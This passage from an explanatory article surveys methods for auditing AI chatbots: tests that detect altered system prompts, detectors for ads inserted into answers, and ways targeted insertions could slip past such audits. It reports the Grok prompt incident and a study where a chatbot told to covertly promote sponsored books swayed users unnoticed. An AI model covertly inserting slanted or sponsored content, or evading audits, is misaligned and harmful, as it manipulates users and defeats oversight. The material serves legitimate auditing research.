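| Hidden change | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
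| Conservative Christian outlook | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

For the Grok 4 test, Kröger and Barkett used the long prompt xAI had published on GitHub and wrote one altered version that favoured conservative Christian values. The test made no mistakes, which suggests that it can work with a realistic prompt. But all 37 detections were of the same heavy edit, and 13 unchanged pairs are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the test raised false alarms on 20% of unchanged pairs, it would raise none in 13 pairs about once in 18 tries. The May instruction would have made a more interesting test, but the researchers could not use it because xAI had never published it.

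The method can also detect changes that don't matter, such as a corrected typo in a system prompt, and it doesn't show what changed. An auditor who ran the test every hour at the 5% significance level could expect about one false alarm a day. The test also depends on averages, so a rare insertion hardly affects the result. If 1% of answers contain a paragraph on South Africa, the average moves only a hundredth as far as it would if all of them did.

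In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues proposed a much cheaper way to detect that a model has changed. Their method sends the model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities it assigns to possible first tokens of its reply. A change in the average probabilities means that something about the model or its setup has changed. In the researchers' experiments, the method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks of a model at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year. Only some developer interfaces provide these probabilities, although all of xAI's available models did when the researchers checked.

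*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), removed that requirement. They look for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin with either of two tokens, because even a tiny change to the model can then switch which token is more likely. They tried this on 131 developer interfaces and found suitable prompts for most of them.

Both papers cite Grok's prompt incidents as a reason for monitoring. Either method might have missed the May incident, because both test developer interfaces and the edit was to the prompt of an account on X. Where the methods do apply, auditors could use them as a cheap alarm and run a full set of neutral prompts only when it goes off, instead of paying for thousands of answers every hour. The answers to those prompts could show whether the change had introduced a new subject.

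### Advertisements inside answers

Advertisers have a reason to want mentions that nobody asked for. OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), and Google had already brought advertising to its AI-written search summaries. Researchers had already been preparing for ads placed within the answer itself. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) introduced a dataset for detecting them, made by having GPT-4 insert ads into answers from Microsoft Copilot and another search engine, YouChat.

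In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) used a larger successor dataset of 44,727 answers, 13,996 of which contained an inserted ad. They trained several detectors on it, then had newer models write ads in styles the detectors hadn't seen. Overt ads praise the product openly, covert ads mention it as one option among several, rational ads list features, and emotional ads appeal to feelings. The table shows the share of ads that three of the detectors found.

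| Detector | Original test ads | New overt, emotional ads | New covert, rational ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, which uses only the words in a sentence | 91.4% | 71.1% | 43.0% |
| MiniLM, which checks pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 93.2% | 62.7% |
| ModernBERT, which labels each token | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The drop for covert ads resembles the difference between Grok's crude replies and a subtler insertion. The best detector nearly eliminated that drop. Its precision was 99.5% on a test where almost a third of the answers contained ads, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the clean answers. At that rate, about 80% of its flags would be right if only 1% of answers had ads, and about 30% would be if 0.1% did.

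These detectors were trained on product advertising, so they might not recognise a political claim. The approach that checks pairs of sentences seems more likely to work on one, because it estimates whether one sentence would normally follow the other in an answer without ads. In Grok's reply about HBO, a paragraph on South Africa came straight after the discussion of the network's name changes. The approach is meant to detect this kind of break, though nobody seems to have tried it on such replies.

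Entrants in Touché's research competition *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* must detect, locate and then remove ads. In its example, a user wants a cheap cold-brew coffee maker and the answer ends by promoting a tea bottle. The organisers want the ad removed and the coffee advice left intact. A similar tool could have kept Henderson's statistics and deleted the rest of the reply, if it could recognise that text as an insertion.

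### Insertions that are hard to catch

Testing a model with irrelevant prompts can't reveal an insertion that appears only in replies on related subjects. Advertising systems already aim for this kind of targeting. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) matches each ad to things users might want, so a question about improving analytical writing could trigger an ad for a grammar checker. It changes the model's word probabilities directly, and only after the model has begun to produce the brand's name on its own. Questions about baseball would therefore turn up no ads for the grammar checker, and the system prompt would contain nothing suspicious.

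A tester looking for a political version would need prompts ranging from unrelated to closely related. For the white genocide claim, these might cover baseball, then farming and refugees, and then South African crime. The baseline is above zero for the closer prompts, because a good answer may mention the claim in order to reject it. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 answers from each period. That is practical for one subject, but the tester has to choose the right subject area beforehand.

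An insertion could also target only some users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* told chatbots a user's position on abortion and later asked them about gun control. Only Grok's answers about guns mirrored the user's position on abortion. Grok changed its stance rather than inserting a subject, but the result shows that information from earlier in a conversation can affect later answers on a different subject. A tester who starts a new conversation for every question would miss this effect.

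If an operator targets 1% of accounts, a tester needs about 300 different accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one targeted account. Asking 300 questions from one account gives a 1% chance. The accounts also have to resemble those of the people being targeted, and the tester may not know who they are.

Selection among relevant facts is harder still. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were "sponsored". When people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, it persuaded fewer people, but the share who reported noticing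 bias fell to 14.6%.

Every recommendation in that experiment was a book offered to somebody who wanted one, so the rate of unprompted mentions would have been zero. Complaints like those that exposed Grok would also have been scarce. The researchers could measure the slant because they had assigned sponsorship at random and knew that sponsored books should have received a fifth of choices by chance.

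Auditors of political answers have no such figure. An answer about South African farm attacks might cite the number of attacks and describe the song "Kill the Boer", yet omit that many of the dead were farm workers and that farm killings are a tiny share of all murders. Every fact it included would be true and relevant. The best available test is probably to count how often each fact appears, then compare the counts with those for an earlier version of the model or for other companies' models. If the counts differed, people would still disagree about which selection was fair.

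A crude filter has the opposite weakness, because it flags legitimate mentions. When OpenAI searched its training data for other creatures, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A filter for "South Africa" would flag an answer about a baseball player born in Cape Town.

Some unrequested information is also valuable. A person who asks which cleaning products remove a stain may need to hear that two of them produce a poisonous gas when mixed. A judge who marked everything outside the literal question as irrelevant would count that warning as a fault, and a company that trained its model to reduce the number of faults would teach it to leave such warnings out.
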